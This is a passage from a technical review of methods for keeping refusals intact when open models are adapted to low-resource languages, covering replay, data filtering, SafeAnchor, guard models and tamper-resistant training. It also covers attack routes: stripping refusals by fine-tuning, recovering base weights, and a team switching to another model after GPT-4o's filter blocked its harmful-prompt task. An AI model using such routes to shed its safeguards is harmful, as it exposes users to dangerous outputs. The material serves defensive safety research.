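The chat vector can't be calculated without the base model, and Microsoft released Phi-4 only as a chat model. Microsoft also withheld the base version of Phi-3, for safety reasons, and EXAONE-3.5, Velvet and Trillion were released only as chat models. SafeMERGE normally uses the base weights too, though Djuhera and colleagues say that other models can supply the safety direction. People adapting Phi-4 to Sinhala therefore can't use the chat vector, which greatly improved refusal in Basque, but they can still use ElChat or protect the chat model during training.

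Withholding a base model prevents some misuse, because a published base model will continue a harmful text without anyone having to remove its refusals first. It protects less against people who can fine-tune, since they can strip the refusals from the public chat model. Much of the burden falls on people who adapt models in good faith, which matters to whether upstream developers have a duty to publish base models.

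A developer can't avoid the dilemma by publishing the chat vector on its own. Anyone could subtract it from the chat model and recover the base:

base = chat − chat vector

A developer could, however, train the private base model on Sinhala text supplied by someone adapting the model, add the chat vector, and release only the finished model. Anyone comparing that model with the original chat model could work out the weight changes from the Sinhala training, but not the base weights. People adapting the model would then depend on the developer being willing to use computing time on their language.

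## Protecting refusals while fine-tuning

Developers can protect refusals during fine-tuning by adding safety examples to the training data, removing harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal, or blocking weight changes in directions that matter for refusal. The gains can be large in English. In one test, Llama 2 7B answered 66.0% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics, but only 0.5% when the training data also included 250 safety examples. Most of these methods need safety examples or refusals that the model already makes, and both are scarce in languages like Hausa and Yoruba.

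### Mixing in safety examples

Alssum and colleagues tested several methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on one task after another without losing what it learned earlier. They used 10,000 safety examples to teach the Llama 2 7B base model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned separate copies on mathematics, film-review sentiment and code. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, then the score on the new task.

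| Method | Mathematics | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

Dark experience replay stores some safety examples along with the original model's logits, its raw scores for every possible next token. Training then minimises

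L = L_new + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where z is the stored logits for a safety example x and f(x) is the current model's. Learning without forgetting uses no safety examples. It keeps the model's hidden states on the new data close to the original's. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that were important for safety, and it did worst.

The stored examples amounted to 5% of the new data. In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Plain mixing, without the logits, gave a rate of 5.8%. In the same test, dark experience replay made the model refuse 14.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with learning without forgetting. But learning without forgetting failed badly when a fifth of the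 data was harmful, which is a risk for anyone who scrapes text from the web.

Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the dataset originally used to train the model to refuse. People adapting open models can seldom do this, because the original developers rarely publish their safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes having the model generate its own safety examples before fine-tuning instead. This won't produce refusals in Yoruba if the model never refuses in that language.

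Translating English examples is difficult because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes sending these requests to a conventional translation service instead. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the harmful words with placeholders, had a model translate the rest, and filled the gaps with harmful, harmless or locally specific terms. This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages, including Amharic.

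After training on a mix of this data and general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.0% of harmful multilingual requests, down from 15.9%, and Olmo 3 7B answered 2.9%, down from 21.5%. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. But the training also lowered Llama's mathematics score from 84.0% to 68.5% and raised Olmo's refusals of harmless prompts from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

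Safety examples in English alone are less reliable. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that safety training in English doesn't transfer reliably to other languages, especially in smaller models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that examples in high-resource languages need to be combined with examples in lower-resource ones. Neuwinger and colleagues may have seen better transfer because they trained on many languages at once.

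General safety examples can also fail to prevent a specific problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that handled private information badly after fine-tuning on acceptable research data. Adding four times as much general safety data didn't reliably fix this.

Another precaution takes almost no extra work. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), developers can preserve more refusals by leaving the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and adding them back when people use the model.

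### Removing examples that weaken refusal

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with large gradients do the most damage to safety training. An example's gradient is large when the model's own answer would differ a lot from the one in the data. The paper's method, which needs no safety data, discards examples with unusually high or low error from each batch, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

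They trained three chat models on four English tasks in turn and averaged the success rate of harmful requests over the four stages. In Qwen2.5 7B the rate was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with a random fifth of the data and 10.2% with the selected fifth. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. Scores on the new tasks were about the same as with ordinary training or slightly better.

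The large-gradient examples were mostly short-answer tasks, with answers averaging 11.5 tokens. The safety scores came from Llama Guard, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues found often marks one-letter replies as unsafe. Some of the apparent safety gain could therefore come from fewer one-letter replies rather than more refusals.

The method also seems poorly suited to a new language. A model trained on little Hausa will assign low probability to most Hausa text, so large gradients may reflect unfamiliar language rather than a threat to refusals. Keeping a fifth of the 472 Burmese examples in the Aya dataset would leave only about 94 for each pass through the data.

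Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, designed a filter called MMSafe for multilingual data. It reads the hidden states that a model produces as it processes each question and answer:

1. Strengthen and then weaken each layer by 20%, and count how many of 2,000 harmful requests per language the model refuses each time. A large difference between the two counts means that the layer matters for refusal.
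2. Choose the layer with the largest total difference across 18 languages, plus two more layers for each language.
3. At each chosen layer, average the hidden states for known safe answers and, separately, for known unsafe ones, using 800 of each per language.
4. Score each training example by how much closer it is to the unsafe average than to the safe one.
5. Add the shared layer's score to the mean score from the two language-specific layers, and train on the fifth of the examples with the lowest totals.

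If r is the example's hidden state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer, the score in step 4 is

s = cos(r, unsafe average) − cos(r, safe average)

The filter uses several layers because the important ones vary by language. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 mattered in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. Different layers also respond to different kinds of harm. For example, layer 3 reacts mainly to individual words, and layer 11 to fraud and hiding evidence.

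The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on the selected data and tested them in 16 languages. On average, the models gave 60.7% fewer harmful answers than models trained on a random fifth of the same data. An earlier filter that reads only one layer reduced them by 54.7%, so reading additional layers helps modestly, though it made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

The average also combines two very different reductions, about 82% on examples labelled safe in a collection built for safety classifiers and only 39% on the Aya dataset, which is much closer to what people use to adapt a model to a new language. Li and colleagues compare the filter with random selection and don't report harmful-answer counts for the models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the original safety survived.

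The 18 languages used to find the layers include Hindi, Arabic and Thai but none from sub-Saharan Africa. For languages outside this set, the filter uses only the shared layer. Someone adapting a model to Yoruba could repeat the search, which scores each layer by how much the number of refusals changes when that layer is strengthened or weakened. But Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the Yoruba prompts in Anyanwu and colleagues' tests. If it still refuses none after these changes, every layer will score zero and the search won't identify any.

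The filter may also remove useful text. The examples it rated most dangerous often included fictional crimes and disasters, so it could discard a good deal of ordinary conflict reporting from a small Hausa collection.

### Blocking updates that affect refusal

A-GEM, which did well in Alssum and colleagues' tests, compares the gradient on the new data with the gradient on stored safety examples. If the two point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient. To a first approximation, the step leaves the error on those examples unchanged.

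SafeAnchor, from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, protects several directions in each layer instead of one overall. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many LoRA parameters, and the protected directions together form the safety subspace. To find them, the method takes 500 safety examples and calculates the gradient g of the log-probability of each correct answer. It then averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

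F = (1/500) Σ g gᵀ

The main eigenvectors of F are the directions in which small changes most affect the safe answers. About eight per layer accounted for 90% of the variance, although a single query matrix has 131,072 LoRA parameters. With those eigenvectors as the columns of V, SafeAnchor changes each training gradient to

g′ = g − VVᵀg

Suppose there are only two parameters and the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the protected direction.

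SafeAnchor relaxes this projection in layers that matter less for safety, and it penalises changes to the model's output on the 500 examples. After each new domain, it measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts and retrains the model briefly on safety examples if the rate has fallen by more than 5%.

Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. The model started with a safety score of 91.4 and a domain score of 38.2.

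| Method | Safety after medicine | After law | After code | Final domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Ordinary LoRA lost 47.8 points of safety, while SafeAnchor lost 6.2 and scored within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA on the new domains. Results were similar on Mistral 7B. SafeAnchor's lead over mixing was 20.4 points after three domains but 7.3 after one. The smaller lead is more relevant to someone adding a single language, because they fine-tune only once.

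The safety score averages refusal, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and freedom from social bias, so part of the 47.8-point loss may come from the other two measures rather than refusal. The starting score of 91.4 also implies at least 74% on TruthfulQA, even with perfect scores on the other two. Bach and colleagues report only about 40% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning, though they may have scored the test differently. A test that added adversarial text to harmful prompts gives better evidence that SafeAnchor protects refusal. The SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of these prompts, compared with 49.3% for the model trained with safety data mixed in and 31.2% for the ordinary LoRA model.

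Mixing looks much weaker in Guo and colleagues' tests than in Alssum and colleagues', perhaps because the training was much stronger. LoRA's scaling ratio multiplied by the peak learning rate is 0.0004 for Guo and colleagues, 16 times the 0.000025 for Alssum and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also left dark experience replay and A-GEM out of their comparison, so they haven't shown that SafeAnchor beats the strongest simple alternatives.

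There may also be no separate safety subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for one, using the weight changes from the models' original chat or safety training. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They conclude that these directions matter for learning in general, not specifically for safety.

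This doesn't refute SafeAnchor, which finds its directions differently and applies them at every training step. But SafeAnchor's results suggest some overlap between safety and domain learning, since strict projection alone raised safety to 79.6 and cut the domain score by 4.4 points. The low number of directions could partly reflect how similar refusals are to one another, so it doesn't prove that there is a distinct safety mechanism.

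*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes a related method that limits how far fine-tuning shifts the hidden-state direction linked to refusal. The paper reports lower safety risks with little loss of performance on the new tasks. Hawkins and colleagues found that the effect of harmless fine-tuning on safety varies between models and languages, so a limit that works in one model may not work in another.

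### Using these methods for a new language

Most of this evidence comes from instruction data in English, whereas people adapting a model often train it on raw text in the new language. MMSafe would need changes for raw text, which has no answers to score. SafeAnchor could be used during training on raw text, but a subspace found from English examples may protect only English refusals. Freezing weights during continued pretraining preserved most of OLMo 2's English safety, but it too may protect only English refusals.

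A few refusal examples in the target language might be enough if the model already detects harm in that language and only has to learn to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models detect harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. However, Oppong and colleagues found very little of the English refusal signal in four African languages, so some models may need much more training.

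The extra work differs considerably between methods:

| Method | Safety data used | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing or replay | 50 to 250 examples per 5,000 new ones | Roughly 1% to 5% more examples |
| Gradient selection | None | 50% more training time |
| MMSafe | 2,000 harmful requests and 1,600 labelled answers per language | About 100 GPU-hours for the whole study |
| SafeAnchor | 500 examples and 200 test prompts | About 30% more time overall |

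SafeAnchor took about two and a half hours per domain on two A100 graphics processors, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a small team. Preparing the data may take longer. If a native speaker needs five minutes to correct each translated example, correcting 250 examples would take about 21 hours.

Training on raw text requires far more safety data if the same proportions apply. At 5% of 200 million tokens, a team would need 10 million tokens of safety examples, or about 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each. Even Neuwinger and colleagues' collection, with more than a million prompts across 44 languages, has fewer than that for the average language. Teams would have to repeat the examples they have or save them for a short round of instruction tuning afterwards. Dark experience replay is also more complicated when an adapter expands the vocabulary, because the original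 model has no logits for the new tokens.

Plain mixing is the sensible place for most small teams to start. It needs no special software, and it is the only one of these methods that can directly teach refusals the original model never made in the target language. The mix should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model doesn't learn to refuse every question about pesticides or medicines.

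## Southeast Asian models, local safety data and guard models

Several chat models adapted to Southeast Asian languages are already available to download, and they differ greatly in safety. In one Indonesian test, Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of prompts and SeaLLMs-v3 to 8.5%. Brief training on about 1,600 Indonesian safety examples removed most of Sailor2's unsafe answers. Teams can also screen requests and answers with a separate guard model, which is unaffected by retraining the chat model, but many guard models work badly in Burmese and Tamil.

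### How safe the regional models are

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The prompts cover 19 types of harm. Twelve, including help with illegal activities, come from an existing English list. The other seven are specific to Indonesia, such as insults to local religions, support for regional separatism and supernatural claims presented as fact.

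The team translated the general prompts from English and replaced foreign details with local ones, so that a US social security number became an Indonesian identity number. For the Indonesian types of harm, they wrote 321 prompts by hand and had QwQ-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, generate about 700 more. They had considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but both models' safety filters blocked the task.

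The first test set has 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. The second has 500 of those prompts in all five varieties, with native speakers correcting the translations. GPT-4o judged each answer by a short list of yes-or-no questions, and an answer counted as unsafe if it got a single "yes". The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Its first two columns of results leave out the 500 prompts in the second set. Malicious requests are those for help with crime, unethical acts or disinformation.

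| Model | First set, all prompts | First set, malicious requests | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 0.0 | – |
| SahabatAI 9B | 19.3 | 5.3 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 | 10.6 | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 6.2 | – |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 8.5 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Sailor2 8B | 36.7 | 28.3 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.6 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

SahabatAI is an Indonesian model that appears, from its full name (gemma2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-v1-instruct), to be built on Gemma 2 9B. It gave almost four times as many unsafe answers as Gemma, but few of them helped with crime. On 226 malicious requests, SahabatAI gave 12 unsafe answers and Gemma gave none. About two-thirds of SahabatAI's unsafe answers were to the Indonesian-specific prompts, where the judge also counted some factual errors as unsafe.

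Sailor2 did badly on every kind of prompt. Its answers averaged 2,150 characters, about four times as long as those of SahabatAI and SeaLLMs-v3, so the judge had more chances to find something wrong. But length can't fully explain the result, since Gemma's answers were twice as long as SahabatAI's and much safer.

It is less clear which models Sailor2 and SeaLLMs-v3 were adapted from. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) lists a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens for SeaLLMs-v3, about the same size as Qwen2.5's, so it probably comes from the Qwen family. Sailor2 may also come from that family. If both do, one is much safer than Qwen2.5 7B and the other is much less safe.

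*IndoSafety* is inconsistent about which version of SEA-LION, a family of models from AI Singapore, it tested. Its tables list a model with 9 billion parameters, the size of the version built on Gemma, but a footnote names an 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama. The tested model gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as its parent if that parent was Gemma, but about half as many if it was Llama.

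As with Jais 3, comparing the model with a known parent can't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the team's later instruction tuning may also have changed its safety. Language training could have raised SahabatAI's unsafe rate from 5% to, say, 30% before later tuning lowered it to 19%, or it could have had no effect and the later tuning caused the entire increase. If the team started from Gemma's base model, the comparison is between Google's safety training and SahabatAI's. Experiments that change only the fine-tuning data, such as those of Hawkins and colleagues, are better evidence of safety erosion.

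### Safer on local topics

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, found that some SEA-LION models were safer than their parents on local topics. Their test covers English and seven regional languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. It has three parts:

- general prompts from English safety tests, which annotators corrected after machine translation
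- requests for content that promotes or explains local taboos, based on 120 things not to do in each country
- pairs of harmless and harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about 1,338 local subjects

The table gives the percentage of safe answers in the seven regional languages.

| Model | General | Taboos | Local subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 76.4 | 72.1 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B (Gemma) | 90.1 | 83.8 | 81.3 |
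| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 | 83.0 | 70.9 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B (Llama) | 94.2 | 90.8 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B (Gemma) | 94.3 | 87.4 | 83.8 |

Both v3 models were 7 to 10 points safer than their parents on taboos and local subjects, but the 9B model was slightly less safe on general prompts. The v4 model was about a point less safe than Gemma 3 27B in every column, which is a small difference, especially since Gemma 3 27B judged the answers in the last two columns.

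All these figures understate how often the models answer harmful requests unsafely, because the test also includes harmless prompts. Half the prompts on local subjects are harmless. If almost all the unsafe answers were to the harmful half, Gemma 2 9B answered about 56% of the harmful requests unsafely and SEA-LION v3 9B about 37%.

The paper concludes that the SEA-LION models also answered more often than their parent models, but it lists identical answer rates for three different models. At least two of those rows must be wrong, so the extra safety could have come from more frequent refusals.

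These results slightly favour the footnote in *IndoSafety*. On that paper's Indonesian-specific prompts in formal Indonesian, 15.4% of SEA-LION's answers were unsafe, compared with 7.3% for Gemma 2 9B and 35.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The v3 models were safer than their parents on local topics, and SEA-LION fits that pattern only if its parent is Llama. The two tests are too different to settle which model is the parent.

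### Repairing Sailor2 with Indonesian examples

Azmi and colleagues tried to make Sailor2 safer because it was the least safe model in their test. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the 2,014 prompts that weren't in the second test set. Each answer rejected the prejudice in the prompt or refused the request, and gave an explanation. They kept a fifth of the examples for validation, which left about 1,600 for training, all in formal Indonesian.

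The training was a single pass with LoRA. The scaling ratio multiplied by the learning rate was 0.00004, a tenth of the value in Hawkins and colleagues' main setting, which weakened refusals. Each cell below gives the number of unsafe answers before and after training.

| Test prompts | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 201 / 35 | 164 / 29 | 196 / 45 | 178 / 45 |
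| 125 malicious requests | 39 / 1 | 26 / 0 | 45 / 4 | 32 / 2 |
| 54 on misinformation | 33 / 15 | 31 / 17 | 31 / 14 | 31 / 15 |
| 123 specific to Indonesia | 57 / 11 | 53 / 5 | 60 / 15 | 54 / 15 |

Unsafe answers to malicious requests almost disappeared, while those involving misinformation only halved, probably because a few examples can teach a model to refuse to help with a crime but can't teach it the facts it gets wrong.

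The improvement in Javanese and Sundanese is the most useful result for people adapting models, because someone with safety examples in a national language may not need a full set for every related local language. Javanese and Sundanese are related to Indonesian, and Sailor2 already supported them, so the result may not extend to a language like Burmese.

The repair did little harm to the model's abilities. Scores on six Indonesian benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest fall was from 91.7% to 90.8% on a test of proverbs. But neither these benchmarks nor *IndoSafety*'s own prompts test whether the repaired model refuses harmless questions.

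The safety test also uses only direct requests, not reworded ones. The training and test prompts came from the same pool, and one model generated many of them, so the repair may work less well on unfamiliar requests. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, which could favour a model that had learned its style. Human reviewers largely agreed with GPT-4o on 200 answers in formal and colloquial Indonesian, but the study reports no human check in Javanese or Sundanese.

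Testing in one variety can also miss failures in another. Of the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from SahabatAI in at least one of two varieties, on average only about a third drew one in both. For Sailor2 before the repair, about half did.

Local safety data also involve political choices. *IndoSafety* requires a model to refuse to advocate separatism and to interpret Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, correctly. Some Papuans might regard the rule on separatism as censorship. Tasawong and colleagues found that annotators in Thailand disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe. They introduced a "sensitive" label for such cases, but existing guard models usually rated these cases confidently as either safe or harmful.

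### How developers train guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the chat model's answer or both, and labels them safe or unsafe. It has its own weights, so retraining the chat model can't weaken it.

Shan and Yang built their guard model, SEALGuard, from SeaLLMs-v3-7B. They collected 29,604 safe and harmful English prompts, including some designed to get past safeguards, and machine-translated them into nine languages used in Southeast Asia. They then trained the model with LoRA on 5% of the resulting dataset, 14,800 prompts, using two consumer graphics cards. They computed the training loss only on the model's verdict for each prompt, so the model learned to classify harmful text without learning to reproduce it.

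SEALGuard caught 97% of the harmful prompts held back for testing, compared with 15% for SeaLLMs-v3 before the training and 49% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. A version with 1.5 billion parameters, which would suit teams with little computing power, caught 96.5%.

These results probably overstate SEALGuard's advantage over Llama Guard. In both the training and test data, every safe prompt came from the Alpaca instruction set and most harmful ones came from another dataset, BeaverTails. A classifier could do well just by recognising each dataset's style. Llama Guard also caught only 59% of the ordinary harmful prompts even in English, so much of the gap may come from a different definition of harm.

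CultureGuard relies less on direct translation. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, its developers used language models to generate culturally specific examples, filtered them with a safety classifier, asked native speakers to check them and trained the guard with LoRA. The training set had 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Thai and Hindi. Lemofouet and colleagues also report that CultureGuard beat guards trained on translated English data in non-English tests and worked in languages missing from its training data.

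CREST covers far more languages with a much smaller model. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built it in four steps:

1. Translate a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and run them through XLM-R, an older multilingual model.
2. Average XLM-R's hidden states for each language, and group the 100 averages into eight clusters.
3. Choose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all.
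4. Translate 30,000 English safety examples into those languages, and train XLM-R to label them safe or unsafe.

Training in one language is meant to help the neighbouring languages in its cluster too. The larger version of CREST, with about 560 million parameters, averaged 86.3 in English. It averaged 84.7 in Thai, 86.3 in Javanese and 83.9 in Hausa, with no safety training in those three languages. Only the smaller version is public, and it scored 77.7 in Thai and 79.1 in Hausa.

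Even these scores need care. They are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Some of the tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. On JailbreakBench, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that guard would score 66.7. The public version of CREST scored 62.4 on that test in Thai, 66.4 in Hausa and 70.9 in Javanese.

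The non-English versions of these tests were also machine-translated. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set of culturally sensitive text, the public version scored 69.4 and the larger one only 56.8.

A more recent guard model, *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), was trained on prompts about Southeast Asian life. The researchers had a SEA-LION model write prompts on 53 cultural subjects in the voices of people of different ages, sexes and countries. They then had each prompt rated ten times on a five-point scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) and averaged the ratings. Prompts averaging below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and those in between sensitive.

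The team then removed examples that a simple classifier could label from individual words, which should reduce the kind of shortcut that SEALGuard may have learned. That left 870,000 examples in each of eight languages. Native speakers checked a sample and found 8.2% of it both poorly written and poorly labelled, mostly in Burmese. The team trained three guards on this data, two based on SEA-LION models and one on Gemma 3 12B.

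### How guards perform in the region's languages

The table shows how well several guards detected the general harmful prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. The first four columns of results are F1 scores, and the last is the percentage of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, averaged over all eight languages. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard, and LionGuard 2 was designed for Singapore. Gemma 3 27B is an ordinary chat model instructed to act as a guard.

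| Guard | English | Thai | Tamil | Burmese | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.1 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 12.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.6 | 62.2 | 54.9 | 32.6 | 10.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 85.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 37.2% |
| LionGuard 2 | 81.1 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 23.9 | 38.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.1 | 51.1 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.6 | 82.7 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 55.1% |

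Every guard did worse in Burmese than in English. OpenAI Moderation, a commercial service, caught almost none of the harmful Burmese prompts. LionGuard 2's results show that local data from one country don't necessarily help in another. Gemma 3 27B scored highest in Burmese, but it flagged 70.5% of the harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would have scored 73.6, only about five points lower.

A guard's F1 depends on the threshold at which it flags a prompt as harmful. Tasawong and colleagues therefore also measured how well each guard ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random ranking would score about 58, the percentage of test prompts that were harmful. In Burmese, ShieldGemma scored 75.4, so it ranked prompts better than chance even though it rarely flagged the harmful ones. Lowering its threshold could help a lot. The researchers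 found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard worked best at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. OpenAI Moderation scored 58.3 in Burmese, no better than chance, so changing its threshold wouldn't help.

False alarms matter because most real requests are harmless. Based on its scores, Llama Guard caught about 57% of the harmful Burmese prompts and wrongly flagged 10.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if ten of every 1,000 requests were harmful, it would catch about six and block about 107 harmless ones. It would probably block fewer harmless requests in real use, because the harmless prompts in safety tests often sound suspicious.

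Guard models also struggle with harms that depend on local knowledge. Llama Guard did not flag a request for a post insisting that Thailand's sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights, although Thai annotators considered the request harmful. On regional-language prompts about taboos, it scored 47.4 for ranking harmful prompts above safe ones, down from 90.4 on general prompts. Part of this drop is due to the test, since only 22% of the taboo prompts counted as harmful and random ranking would score about 22.

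SEA-Guard's largest version scored 61.7 on the taboo prompts, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B, a strong general guard. On general prompts in the regional languages, it scored 93.6 against Qwen3Guard's 91.0. Many of the researchers who built the guard also built the test, so results from another group would be more convincing. SEA-Guard does not cover Lao or Khmer because Tasawong and colleagues had no tests in those languages.

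### When a guard doesn't protect users

A guard model that doesn't understand the language gives little protection, and adapting the chat model can make this worse. If better comprehension triples the chat model's harmful answers in Hausa, as in the earlier worked example, a guard whose Hausa hasn't improved must catch two-thirds of them to bring the number back to its level before adaptation.

One alternative is to translate everything into English before screening it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. They also cite evidence that some harms change meaning in translation, so the method will miss some of what a native speaker would notice.

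The results also depend on what a deployer does with the prompts a guard flags. In one of Tasawong and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 27B alone gave safe responses to 91.5% of prompts and answered 79.2% without refusing. Blocking the prompts that Llama Guard flagged raised the safe share to 96.8% but cut the share answered to 61.8%. When flagged prompts were instead passed to Gemma with a warning, 94.7% of responses were safe and 69.3% of prompts were answered. Some of the lost answers were to harmful requests, so the drop overstates the loss to ordinary users. A warning still relies on the chat model's judgement, which adaptation may have weakened.

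A guard model is a separate download, so it only works if the deployer chooses to install and run it. An attacker will leave it out. A clinic or school may also leave it out, because running an 8-billion-parameter guard beside a chat model of the same size roughly doubles the memory needed. The public version of CREST would increase memory use by only about 3%, but its weak results in Thai and Hausa make it a poor substitute for refusals in the chat model itself.

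## Tamper-resistant training and how it fares under test

Upstream developers can try to build in safeguards that survive later training by anyone. They can train the model against simulated attacks, scramble its internal response to harmful text, or filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The first two approaches have mostly failed under independent testing. Hossain and colleagues got harmful answers out of all 21 models they tried, including five with special defences. Filtering has held up better, but it keeps narrow technical knowledge out of the model and doesn't preserve refusal. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these defences survives continued pretraining in a new language, or whether a model with them learns the language as well as an ordinary one.

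### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, prepares a model for harmful retraining by rehearsing it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeat four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
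2. Measure how badly the safeguard now fails in the copy.
3. Work out which change to the weights would reduce that failure.
4. Apply the change to the original model, along with a correction that preserves its ordinary abilities, and discard the copy.

The team repeated the whole cycle, called the outer loop, 750 times to restrict dangerous knowledge and 100 times to protect refusal. The aim is to find the weights that minimise

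λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

where

- θ is the model's weights, which the developer adjusts
- attack(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks drawn from a chosen set
- D_TR is a set of safety examples, and L_TR is the attacked model's error on them, which is low if the safeguard has survived
- D_retain is a set of harmless examples, and L_retain is low if the model still handles them well
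- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts.

The second goal has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

Here x is a harmless text, L_LM is the model's error in predicting the text's next tokens, h is the hidden states, and θ₀ denotes the weights before this stage of training. The squared term penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text.

Calculating step 3 exactly would require tracing how a small change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, and the gradient of L_TR at 1.4 is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, TAR applies that gradient to the original weight, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.95. The approximation makes the training practical to run, but it's accurate only if the attack would cause much the same shift from the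 new starting point.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. In the team's tests, maximising the attacker's training error only delayed the attack, as the error jumped for the first few steps and then fell. For dangerous knowledge, they trained the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, which held the attacker back for the whole simulated run. For refusal, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation.

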